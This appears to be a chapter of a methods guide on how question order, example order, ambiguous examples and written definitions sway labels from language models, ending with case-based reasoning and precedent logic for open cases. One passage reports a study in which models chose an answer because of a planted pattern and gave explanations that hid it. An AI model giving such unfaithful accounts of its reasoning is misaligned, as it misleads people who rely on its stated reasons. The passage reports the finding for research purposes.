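The same comparison works for a model, and it can show that an average is misleading. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, gave open models a survey in which respondents rate an affordable-housing project twice, once at 2 miles from their home and once at an eighth of a mile. Among people, homeowners' support fell more than renters' when the project was closer, a difference of −0.285 on a four-point scale. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest with −0.242, but its figure was 0.367 higher when the nearby project came first than when the distant one did. If both orders counted equally, the results were about −0.06 with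 the nearby project first and −0.43 with the distant one first, so only their average was close to the human figure.

Reversing the order of the questions shows that position matters but not why, because the second question follows both the first question and its answer. To isolate the effect of the first answer, an evaluator can write it into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as "yes" and once as "no", and compare how the model answers the second question.

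The two tests can give different results. If A is the first question and B the second, then

$$P(B\ \text{yes}) = P(A\ \text{yes})\,P(B\ \text{yes}\mid A\ \text{yes}) + P(A\ \text{no})\,P(B\ \text{yes}\mid A\ \text{no})$$

Suppose the model says "yes" to question B half the time when B comes first. When B follows question A, the model says "yes" to B 73% of the time after a "yes" to A and 27% of the time after a "no". If it says "yes" to A half the time, it still says "yes" to B half the time overall, so comparing B's overall rates in the two orders doesn't show the effect of the answer to A. If it says "yes" to A 90% of the time, it says "yes" to B 68% of the time when B comes second.

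### How much one earlier answer matters

Armstrong fixed the first answer in 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranging from half a billion to about 72 billion parameters. The questions concerned 120 entities, divided equally among activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each type had six yes/no questions. For activities, these were whether the activity is a sport, a game, an art form, physically demanding, dangerous or mainly a hobby. Any two of the six questions can be asked in either order, which gives 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in total.

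The system prompt, which gives the model its instructions before the conversation starts, told it to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Armstrong then inserted "Yes" or "No" as the first answer, so that the two conversations differed by exactly one token. Averaging over two prompts that listed the answer words in opposite orders balanced the separate effect of option order. The *coupling* is the difference between the log-odds $\ell$ of the second answer in the two conversations:

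$$\kappa = \ell(\text{second}\mid\text{first "yes"}) - \ell(\text{second}\mid\text{first "no"})$$

Like the pulls that Huang measured, a coupling matters most near a tie. Here is what a coupling of 2 does in two cases:

| Log-odds after "no" | Log-odds after "yes" | Chance of "yes" after "no" | Chance of "yes" after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 5 | 95% | 99% |

The first case changes by 46 percentage points and the second by only 4. At temperature 0, only the first label flips. The same earlier answer can therefore change the label of an open input that the model is nearly undecided about, without changing the label of a settled one.

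In 21 of the 22 models, the inserted answer changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models, the average change was 71 points.

A positive coupling means that the second answer follows the first, as in the Gallup poll. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half the pairs had a positive coupling. Some negative couplings make sense, since a respondent who has just called chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Someone who has called chess physically demanding also has a reason to call it a sport, so coupling between questions about the same thing isn't always a fault. Armstrong acknowledges that removing it may be undesirable in tasks that require consistency.

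It would be harder to defend letting the label for one item, such as poker, change the label for another, such as chess. Armstrong's pairs don't measure this because each pair concerns a single entity.

### What carries the earlier answer inside the model

At each token, a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *direction* is a pattern of change in one of these lists, in which some numbers rise and others fall in fixed proportions. Armstrong found the relevant direction by subtracting the activations after an inserted "No" from those after an inserted "Yes" and averaging the differences over many questions.

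Holding the activations at their average position along that direction, through a range of the model's layers, removed the information about which answer came first. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, whereas doing the same with a random direction left at least 75%, and usually nearly all of it. Most of the influence of an earlier answer therefore depends on a single direction, which is the same whether the questions are about chess or tomatoes.

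How the rest of the model uses this direction is much less stable. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 12% of the pairs had a positive coupling under the survey prompt, compared with 81% under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The logical relation between "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" is the same under both prompts, so it can't explain the reversal. The five other models that Armstrong compared this way used mostly similar internal components under both prompts. Still, an order effect that an evaluator measures under one system prompt may not have the same sign under another.

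Removing the direction also changes a model's answers to questions asked on their own, apparently because the direction carries part of the model's general leaning towards "yes" or "no". With the least damaging removal method, two small Qwen3 models kept only 60% and 66% of those answers. Starting a fresh conversation for each question removes the earlier answer without altering the model.

These results don't show how closed frontier models carry an earlier answer forward, or whether they use a single direction to do so. Outsiders can't read those models' activations, and Armstrong tested older, mostly small models. Armstrong also turned off reasoning in the hybrid Qwen3 models and inserted the first answers instead of letting the models produce them.

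Tests of closed models have had mixed results. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that the probability estimates of GPT-4o and a Claude model changed substantially depending on whether they judged the likelihood of the evidence before or after judging the hypothesis itself. By contrast, *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found little difference between having OpenAI's o3 estimate the chance of a draw before or after the first player's chance of winning.

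### An equality that human answers satisfy

Although the ratings in the Gallup poll moved by 7 or 8 points, the share of people who gave the two men different ratings was almost the same in both orders, 22.1% in one and 22.5% in the other. The difference between these shares is

$$q = P(\text{answers differ}\mid A\text{ first}) - P(\text{answers differ}\mid B\text{ first})$$

The *QQ equality* is the condition $q = 0$. QQ stands for "quantum question", because the equality follows from a model of question order that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. Kang cites earlier work in which the equality held closely across 72 datasets of human answers.

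Kang proves with an ordinary rule that the equality doesn't require anything quantum. Under this rule, a respondent repeats the first answer with probability $r$, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. With $r = 0.4$, the rule turns the first-position ratings in the Gallup poll into second-position ratings of 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore, very close to the real ones. It also predicts the same rate of differing answers in both orders. That rate, 30%, is too high, presumably because the rule ignores that people's opinions of the two men were already related.

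The rule also does not explain human answers in general. It predicts larger order effects when the two first-position ratings are further apart, but the earlier researchers found almost no such relation.

### Checking for saturation

Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose couplings reversed in Armstrong's experiment. Of the 18 question pairs, ten came from historical surveys, five were new and three had changed names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check for memorised answers. For each pair, Kang recorded the probability of each answer to the first question, then inserted each answer in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of each combination of answers. Kang then repeated this with the questions in reverse order.

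The equality failed for 13 pairs and held, to within 0.02, for five. However, 17 of the 18 pairs were *saturated*, which Kang defines as having more than half of a pair's measured answer distributions put over 99% on one answer. The failures therefore do not establish that the model answers sequences of questions differently from people. Telling the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the survey hardly reduced saturation, which occurred in seven of the eight pairs tested this way.

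One pair satisfied the equality even though the order of the questions changed the answers. In one order, the model said "yes" to both questions with a probability of 39% and "no" to both with a probability of 61%. In the reverse order, it always said "no" to both. The chance of "yes" to each question thus changed by 39 percentage points, but $q$ was zero because the model's second answer always matched its first.

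Even the apparent spread in that pair came largely from which letter stood for "yes". The model answered A or B, and Kang tried both assignments. The 39% is the average of 68% under one assignment and 9% under the other. For another pair, $q$ was −0.56 under one assignment and +0.92 under the other. Swapping the letters changed whether the equality held in four of the 13 pairs with letter labels.

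Kang found that just swapping the meanings of A and B could reverse nearly certain answers. A next-word probability of 99% therefore isn't necessarily 99% confidence that chess is a sport, or a prediction that 99% of people would say so.

Kang tested only one model, but Armstrong's data allow a rough comparison with others. In those data, saturation was common but not universal when models were asked the second question alone. The two smallest instruction-tuned models never gave one answer a probability above 99%, while Qwen2.5-32B did so on 91% of test pairs, the highest share among the instruction-tuned models. The share was 42% for Llama 3.1 8B and 88% for the model Kang used.

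One earlier word can change even a nearly certain answer. The inserted first answer changed this model's probability of "yes" by 17 points on average. In 12% of pairs, neither answer had over 99% probability when the question was asked alone. Even if all of those pairs had gone from 0 to 100%, they would account for only 12 of the 17 points. Some of the other 88% must therefore have changed considerably too.

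Before treating next-word probabilities as degrees of belief, an evaluator should check how many are above 99% or below 1%, and repeat some questions with the labels swapped. If most are that extreme, graded ratings like those Huang used may be more informative. Less extreme probabilities aren't sufficient evidence of belief, because Qwen3-0.6B had no pairs beyond those limits, yet inserting a single answer changed its probabilities by 71 points.

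The cause of saturation is unclear. Kang suggests that instruction tuning may encourage committed answers, that the letter labels may bias the choice, or that the model may actually favour one answer strongly. Sampling one model many times with the same prompt wouldn't reproduce the variety of a population of respondents. Kang proposes combining several personas or models instead and reporting the results for each separately, because opposite violations of the equality can cancel out in the total.

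### The order of worked examples

A prompt can also contain *worked examples*, such as "darts: sport" and "crossword solving: not a sport", before the input to classify. The examples may suggest which feature makes something a sport, but their order carries no information about whether chess is a sport.

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in studies from 2021 and 2022, reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and bad orders left models little better than guessing.

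The differences they measured themselves are much smaller. They tested 15 models with ten sets of examples per task, each in ten random orders. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. Order mattered nearly as much as the choice of examples, and the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about 6 points apart. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than choice (2.3 points against 2.0). They didn't test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model.

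*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) treats order effects as minor in its simpler tasks, because the standard deviation across orders was only about 11% of the average prediction error. As with rewording, we can't tell from either average how many individual labels changed.

More examples usually help in ordinary classification. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, found that results were most sensitive to order with two categories and few examples. This sensitivity fell quickly with more examples. With more than two categories, it was moderate and changed less.

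The opposite happened with examples that include written reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the same examples in five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. As the number of examples grew towards 128, the variation stayed low for classification but increased for mathematics and detective-story questions, in models with and without a reasoning mode. Adding an explanation to every example of a sport might therefore make the order matter more, although the study didn't test classification with explanations.

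A stable average can also result from opposing effects. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that reordering twelve examples didn't change a model's average preference for the correct label. But when the researchers disabled 24 internal components that they call "brakes", the model favoured whichever label came last. The intact model therefore has both a tendency to favour the latest label and something that counteracts it, and the two may not cancel for every input.

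When the correct labels are known, an evaluator can search for a good order for the examples in the prompt. In *Order Matters*, Li and colleagues found that testing 16 to 32 orders on a separate set of classification examples was enough to reach over 98% of the best order's accuracy. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another, so the evaluator has to repeat the search for each task.

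Optimising the order of examples doesn't work for open inputs, because there is no correct label to optimise for and the chosen order may decide the answer. It is better to run several random orders, repeat each one to measure the variation between runs, and record how often each label appears. If the model labels chess a sport whenever the last example is a sport, and never otherwise, the list of examples is determining the label.

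## Finding which feature or definition decided the label

Whatever their order, worked examples can leave a label undetermined because they may not show which feature defines the category. Suppose a prompt contains restaurant reviews labelled 1 or 0. Every review labelled 1 praises the food, and every review labelled 0 complains about the service. The next review says the soup was cold and greasy. If the labels stand for praise and complaint, the answer is 0, but if they stand for food and service, it is 1. Both rules fit every example, so adding more examples of the same kind would not settle the label.

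If a model says that chess is not a sport, its answer could come from the lack of physical exertion in chess, from a definition in the prompt, or from a notion of sport that the model acquired in training. To find out which rule the model followed, an evaluator needs to test it on items where the rules give different labels.

### Why similarity does not settle the matter

The cold soup review resembles the praise in topic and the complaints in sentiment, so giving it the label of the "most similar" reviews isn't a rule by itself. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that such comparisons are empty until someone names the relevant respects. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner. Some respects can still be better than others for a given purpose, since the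 pilot has a good reason to compare weights.

Goodman had raised a related problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with a word he invented, "grue". It applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Until that date, every green emerald examined is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Goodman answered that people are right to generalize with words they have often generalized with before, such as "green". A model trained on human text presumably picks up much of that habit, which helps when the user wants the usual category and hurts when they want an unusual one.

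Satosi Watanabe proved a mathematical version of the point, known as the ugly duckling theorem, and set it out in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969). Take two yes/no features, exertion and competition, which give four kinds of activity. If any set of these kinds counts as a property, there are $2^4 = 16$ properties. Two different kinds share a property when the set contains both, and each of the other two kinds may be in the set or not, so any two kinds share $2^2 = 4$ properties. With $n$ kinds, the number is always

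$$2^{\,n-2}$$

Chess and football are both competitive, while chess and gardening are alike in having exactly one of the two features. Anyone who finds the second similarity artificial is giving that property less weight. Watanabe's proof shows that unless some properties count more than others, all pairs of distinguishable objects are equally similar. It doesn't establish which weights are right or which ones a particular person or model uses.

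Amos Tversky, in *Features of Similarity* (1977), put weights into a formula. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of two objects and $f$ measures how much a set of features counts, then

$$S(a,b) = w\,f(A \cap B) - u\,f(A - B) - v\,f(B - A)$$

Shared features make two things more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less similar. Tversky argued that the weight of each feature depends on what else is in the comparison. When people chose the country most similar to Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. On Tversky's account, people grouped the countries by political system when Poland was an option and by geography when Norway was.

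A simpler explanation is that Norway took votes from Sweden, and Poland from Hungary, because the countries in each pair are alike. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's Diagnosticity Principle*, reproduced the effect but found no sign of it once they had ruled out this kind of substitution. It is therefore uncertain how much the comparison set changes the weights themselves. Whatever the mechanism, an evaluator should still keep the set fixed, because a list that puts chess next to rowing may produce a different label from one that puts chess next to poker.

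### Using ambiguous examples as a test

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, made this problem into a test for language models. In their illustration, positive film reviews have the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews the label 0, and a positive restaurant review then separates the two rules. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the labels that the two rules give, the design requires

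$$h_1(x) = h_2(x)\ \text{for every example}, \qquad h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)\ \text{for every test item}$$

The result is the share of test items that the model labels according to each rule. The two shares add up to 100%, and 50% means no preference. The first rule gives the answer 1 for half the test items and 0 for the other half, so a bias toward one label can't be mistaken for a preference between features. The test used 1,200 items, and each prompt had 16 examples in random order.

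The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Both generally labeled text by sentiment rather than by topic, length, punctuation or the presence of particular words. On natural language inference and question answering, the base model tended to follow shallow features, such as whether two texts used the same words, while the tuned model followed the dataset's intended feature. On toxicity, neither model clearly favored one feature.

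Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature. They used label words that name the feature (such as "short" and "long"), an instruction, an explanation after each example, or new examples in which the two rules disagree. The table gives the results for text-davinci-002 on sentence pairs. The intended rule used the feature in each column heading, and the competing rule was whether the first sentence implies the second.

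| Help given to the model | Government text or fiction | Sentence length | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 27% | 39% |
| Label words that name the feature | 96% | 23% | 36% |
| Instruction | 71% | 34% | 35% |
| Explanation after each example | 76% | 54% | 42% |
| Half the examples separate the rules | 66% | 40% | 52% |

Two label words steered the model towards genre more effectively than eight examples that contradicted the competing rule. For length, the model still followed the wrong rule on most test items after seeing eight such examples. Si and colleagues suggest that examples may work partly by helping a model recognise a task it has already learned, which would explain why it is easier to steer a model towards genre than towards sentence length. Instructions lowered the average share for the intended alternative feature by 2.4 points in the base model but raised it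 by 24.2 points in the tuned one.

### Ambiguous examples in newer models

Those two models are several generations old. Newer experiments often fix the intended rule in advance and measure how much ambiguous examples lower accuracy. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) used models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. In one task, the model was given a country and had to name the sport that the test had assigned to it, using either examples that identified the rule or ambiguous ones. Accuracy was higher with the examples that identified the rule, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. Adding examples is therefore a poor remedy if they are ambiguous in the same way as the original ones.

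A few clear examples can be enough when the intended rule is familiar. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested Gemma-2 2B, a small model, on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense. A verb like "put" is an ambiguous example because its past tense is the same as its present, so the rule could also be to copy the word. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, the model was still right 95% of the time, and most of its mistakes were copying the verb unchanged. Si and colleagues' model did much worse when the intended rule was sentence length, even with half its examples clear, possibly because it had to abandon a familiar rule for an odd one.

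In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified components inside language models whose output, translated into words, describes the task. For a question about the capital of Japan, one of them yields "cities". In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 73% of these components were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated them more weakly, and ambiguous examples could activate a competing task, such as naming a product's country when the user wanted its producer. Strengthening the right components corrected some of the failures, which is causal evidence that they affect the answer. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, so they have to get their evidence by changing the input.

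### Shape against texture

Image researchers had used the same design earlier. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed the pictures to people and to convolutional neural networks, then the standard image classifiers, without indicating whether shape or texture should count. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and the network ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. After the same network was trained on pictures with the textures of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference therefore depended on the training pictures and was not fixed by the network's design.

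The percentages don't show how well a model recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the original pictures and the texture in 21%. Some pictures hardly show one of the cues, and people's agreement about the textures, corrected for chance, was just 0.29. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other, and concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape. This is compatible with the cue-conflict results, because cue-conflict tests measure which cue decides the label, while suppression tests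 measure how much the model depends on each cue.

Vision-language models take a picture and a text prompt together, so the prompt can ask them to classify by shape or by texture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found that most such models already favoured shape, in 53% to 74% of their multiple-choice decisions. With prompts that asked for one cue or the other, including some optimised by another model, the figure ranged from 49% to 72%, so even the most effective texture prompts left the two cues about equal. In the 2018 experiments, telling people to ignore the shape also had a limited effect, lowering their figure from 96% to about 70%. The three models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues examined put nearly all the probability on one cue, so their answers did not show that the picture also supported another.

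*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) compared drawings that can be seen as either of two animals with matched drawings that show only one. Adding "It starts with 'r'" to the question made the answer "rabbit" much more likely for the ambiguous drawings. The hint had essentially no effect on drawings that showed only the other animal. This is what one would hope for, since the hint influenced the choice between readings that the picture supported and did not create a new one.

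Words inside the picture can affect the label much more strongly. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), seven models had to name the animal in a line drawing of a cat with "DOG" written across it. Six of them answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, and Grok 4 Fast did so in 38 of 50 when the question was in English. The question is slightly ambiguous, and a more detailed drawing might have led more models to answer "Cat". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that the image usually outweighed language when an object's colour in the picture differed from its expected colour. The models reported the colour they were shown on 64% to 79% of clear images. A model's preference between two cues may therefore not carry over to another pair.

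### The written definition or the model's own concept

Both the definition in the prompt and what the model learned about the word in training can affect the label. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this". The message can be toxic under the rules of an online game, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't attack a protected group. A model asked to find "toxic" messages may apply the game's definition, the definition of hate speech, or a different one.

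The full study, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), tested nine models on five main toxicity datasets, each with its own definition. The models included Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, all older than current frontier models. They labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset with no definition, with that dataset's own definition, with examples, and with other datasets' definitions.

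The borrowed definitions changed the labels. Narrow ones, which require an attack on a group, produced 7 to 12 percentage points too few positive labels, and the two broadest produced 9 to 13 points too many. But the right definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Further instructions or examples corrected 34.8% of the errors that models made without a definition. They corrected 52% of the errors made with a stated confidence between 60 and 70 out of 100, and 21% of those above 90.

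An "error" here is a mismatch with the dataset's label, which on an open text may not be the model's mistake, so the models did not necessarily ignore the definition in the other 65% of cases. One borrowed definition of hate speech scored 82.6%, slightly more than the right definitions, so the human annotators may not have followed their written rules very closely. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

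The model's average confidence was between 85% and 91% under every definition, right or wrong, so it did not help to detect a wrong one. Someone who pastes in the wrong definition will therefore get no warning. This isn't necessarily a fault in the model, which has no access to the policy the user had in mind. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) describes a similar risk with definitions that lack detail, where a model supplies plausible labels without raising the questions an expert annotator would have raised.

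Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, created a sharper conflict by exchanging the definitions of different labels. In a set of news reports about protests, for example, "rally" might get the definition that belongs to "march". A model that follows the codebook should then change its labels accordingly. These are the results for Mistral 7B, averaged over ten such rearrangements:

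| Texts | Follows the new definition | Keeps the original label | Chooses another label | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 categories) | 11% | 56% | 32% | 1% |
| Political violence in Pakistan (12) | 13% | 21% | 65% | 1% |
| Party manifestos (49) | 3% | 30% | 58% | 9% |

The results in the last two rows reflect confusion as much as reliance on the old meaning. Fine-tuning (further training) on the human-labelled texts increased the share of original labels by 5 to 29 percentage points for both small models tested, but did not reliably improve adherence to the definitions. A model can therefore become more accurate on the normal task by reproducing past labels more closely.

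A person might also assume that a codebook defining "rally" as a march contained a misprint, so keeping the original label isn't plainly unreasonable. This may be why the two studies seem to disagree. Casanova and colleagues moved the boundary of a familiar concept, and the models partly followed the change, whereas Mishra and colleagues attached a familiar word to a different concept. Relabelling the worked examples to match the new definitions substantially increased adherence. This may not always work, since *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot reverse the meanings of labels such as "positive" and "negative" from examples.

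### Changing one feature at a time

These experiments suggest a test that anyone can run on a single category. The evaluator lists the features that might decide the label, writes descriptions that differ in only one of them, and checks whether the label changes. Chess is a poor subject because a model given a description of chess without championships has still learned in training that chess has them. An invented game avoids this problem. For example, the evaluator could describe Velk, a two-player board game with national championships, whose players sit throughout. In a second description, the players run ten metres between moves and everything else stays the same.

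A single change can mislead. For example, imaginary model A calls Velk a sport only if it has both exertion and championships, imaginary model B calls it a sport if it has either, and imaginary model C calls it a sport if it has exertion.

| Exertion | Championships | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | not a sport | not a sport | not a sport |
| No | Yes | not a sport | sport | not a sport |
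| Yes | No | not a sport | sport | sport |
| Yes | Yes | sport | sport | sport |

If the evaluator starts with the version in the second row and adds exertion, A and C both change their labels, so the test can't tell them apart. If the evaluator starts with the last row and removes either feature, B's label stays the same, and it looks as though neither feature matters. Testing all four versions solves both problems. Where the log-odds $\ell$ are available, the effect of exertion is

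$$E_c = \ell(\text{exertion}, c) - \ell(\text{no exertion}, c)$$

with $c$ standing for championships or no championships. If the two values of $E_c$ differ by more than repeated runs and rewordings do, the effect of exertion depends on whether there are championships.

Someone has to check that only the intended feature changed. Running between moves might also make Velk sound more like a television stunt. Adding exertion in a second way, such as with heavy pieces, would help rule out that impression as the cause of a changed label. For features of the wording, a short program is more reliable than a model. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, Qwen3-32B agreed with exact checks for features such as keywords and comma counts 93.9% of the time. The study still used the programs, partly because models had trouble with counting and combined conditions.

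The evaluator also tests the definition this way, keeping the description of Velk fixed and removing one clause from the definition, such as the requirement of physical effort. Then the evaluator restores the clause and replaces the word "sport" with a meaningless name, such as "category K". If the label differs between "sport" and "category K" under the same definition, the word itself affected the label. These tests identify which features affect the label, but not which ones should. Earlier decided cases may help answer that question.

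Asking the model for its reason is quicker, but the reason it gives may not be what decided the label. A model that says "not a sport" will probably cite the lack of exertion, because that is the usual argument in its training texts, and it could do so even if the order of the options determined its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often even on questions where it was wrong, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, and a newer one may report its reasons more faithfully, but its explanation alone wouldn't show whether it does.

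Models' self-descriptions carry some information about how they label. Casanova and colleagues asked each model what makes content toxic and measured how closely its answer matched the dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models with a closer match tended to label more accurately. The correlation was 0.41, or about 17% of the variation in accuracy, which is useful for choosing a model but too little to explain a particular label. A stated reason is better treated as a hypothesis to test. If the model says that Velk isn't a sport because the players sit, but gives the same label when they run, sitting alone doesn't explain the label.

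## Deciding open cases by comparison with earlier ones

The definitions don't settle which features should decide the label of an open input. Courts face the same problem, and they sometimes handle it by comparing the new case with earlier ones. A *precedent* is an earlier decision that settles or guides a new one. Precedents can make decisions about similar inputs consistent, and anyone who departs from one must name a relevant difference between the cases. They can't reveal a correct label if the content doesn't determine one.

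*Case-based reasoning* makes this a four-step procedure. The decision-maker retrieves earlier cases that resemble the new one, then compares their *factors*, the features that count for or against an outcome. Next, the decision-maker either follows a precedent or *distinguishes* it by pointing to a difference that justifies another outcome. Finally, the decision-maker records the new decision and its factors for later use.

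### HYPO and CATO

Two computer programs made these steps explicit long before language models existed. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed HYPO in the 1980s to argue about American trade secrets law. Bench-Capon explains in *HYPO'S Legacy* that the similarities that matter in law may have little to do with appearance. In one line of cases, a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn all counted as relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous without looking it. HYPO therefore compared cases along 13 *dimensions*, legally relevant aspects such as the size of the competitive advantage the defendant gained. One end of a typical dimension favours the plaintiff and the other favours the defendant.

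HYPO had only 33 cases, far too few for statistical prediction. It produced a three-step argument instead of naming a winner. One side cites a similar case with a favorable outcome. The other side points out how that case differs from the new one and cites counterexamples, and the first side then answers both points. HYPO ranked one precedent above another only if it shared with the new case every dimension that the other shared, plus at least one more. In a dispute about rivets, a precedent with three shared dimensions did not outrank one with two, because the three did not include those two. HYPO could therefore leave precedents unranked and present the arguments for both sides, which suits an open case better than a forced choice.

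Rissland and Ashley also wanted HYPO to use hypothetical cases. When a new case falls between precedents with different outcomes, a person can vary one dimension at a time and ask where the outcome should change. This resembles the one-feature test for models, but it tests a person's judgment about the right outcome. Bench-Capon notes that the finished program used hypotheticals less than one might have hoped.

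Ashley's later program CATO, a project with his student Vincent Aleven, replaced dimensions with factors, which a case either has or lacks. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) defines a CATO factor as a "defeasible, stereotypical fact pattern that favors one side". "Defeasible" means other factors can outweigh it. CATO also arranged its factors in a hierarchy under the more general concerns they support.

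### When a precedent settles a new case

A decision-maker who has an argument for each side still needs to know when a precedent leaves no choice. In *The Logic of Precedent*, the philosopher John Horty (2025) examines how earlier decisions can bind later courts and still leave them free to respond to new situations. His simplest account is the *result model*, which *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) summarises. Under this model, a precedent forces its outcome on a new case if the new case has all the factors that favoured that outcome in the precedent and no additional factors against it. The argument for the outcome is then at least as strong as it was the first time.

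Suppose a website's moderators decide whether to remove posts for harassment, and they recognise four factors:

- r1: the post names a private person (for removal)
- r2: the post urges others to contact that person (for removal)
- k1: the post concerns a public matter (for keeping)
- k2: the post quotes someone in order to criticise them (for keeping)

The moderators have removed Case A, which had r1, r2 and k1, and kept Case B, which had r1 and k2. Let $R$ be the set of factors for removal in a post and $K$ the set of factors for keeping it. If the moderators removed a precedent $P$, it forces the removal of a new post $N$ when

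$$R_P \subseteq R_N \quad\text{and}\quad K_N \subseteq K_P$$

For a precedent that they kept, $R$ and $K$ swap. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) uses an equivalent condition to define when one case is relevant to another.

| New post | Comparison with Case A (removed) | Comparison with Case B (kept) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1, r2 | same factors for removal, none for keeping | lacks k2 and adds r2 | remove |
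| r1, k1, k2 | lacks r2 and adds k2 | same factors, plus k1 for keeping | keep |
| r1, r2, k2 | adds k2, a factor for keeping | adds r2, a factor for removal | neither precedent forces a result |

The last post might name a landlord's assistant, quote her rude message to a tenant to criticise it, and end with "Write and tell her what you think". Someone who wants to remove it can cite Case A, and the other side can reply that the post in Case A did not quote anyone to criticise them. Someone who wants to keep it can cite Case B, and the other side can reply that the post in Case B did not urge anyone to get in touch. HYPO's ranking of precedents doesn't help, because the new post shares r1 and r2 with Case A and r1 and k2 with Case B, and neither pair contains the other.

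Four factors can combine in 16 ways, and these two precedents settle six of them. The other ten include at least one easy case, a post about a public matter with no factor for removal, which nobody would want to remove. So an input isn't necessarily open just because no precedent forces a result.

Precedents settle more cases when they include reasons. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) compares the result model with Horty's *reason model*, in which the record also states which factors the decision-maker considered sufficient for the outcome. Suppose the moderators remove the post about the landlord's assistant and call it Case C. If they record only the outcome, Case C settles one more of the 16 combinations. If they also record that r2 was sufficient, it settles three instead: r2 alone, r2 with k2, and the original combination.

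The moderators could not have given r1 alone as their reason, because they had kept Case B on the basis of k2 even though r1 was present, which ranks k2 above r1. Precedents can therefore rule out a reason for a decision while leaving its outcome open. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) argues that courts build up a shared ranking of reasons, one case at a time, more than they make and change rules. The ranking may stay incomplete for a long time. Even after Case C, a post with all four factors remains undecided, because no precedent has weighed k1 and k2 together against the factors for removal.

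### How framing re-enters

Once the moderators have listed the factors, the rule gives the same result whether they ask "Should we remove this?" or "Should we keep this?" But someone has to choose the factors, find them in the post and select the precedents, and framing can affect each of these tasks.

The choice of factors can reverse the result, even when every factor listed is accurate. If the moderators leave k2 off their list, the post about the landlord's assistant has only r1 and r2, and they must remove it under Case A. If they leave out r2 instead, the post has exactly the same factors as Case B, so they must keep it.

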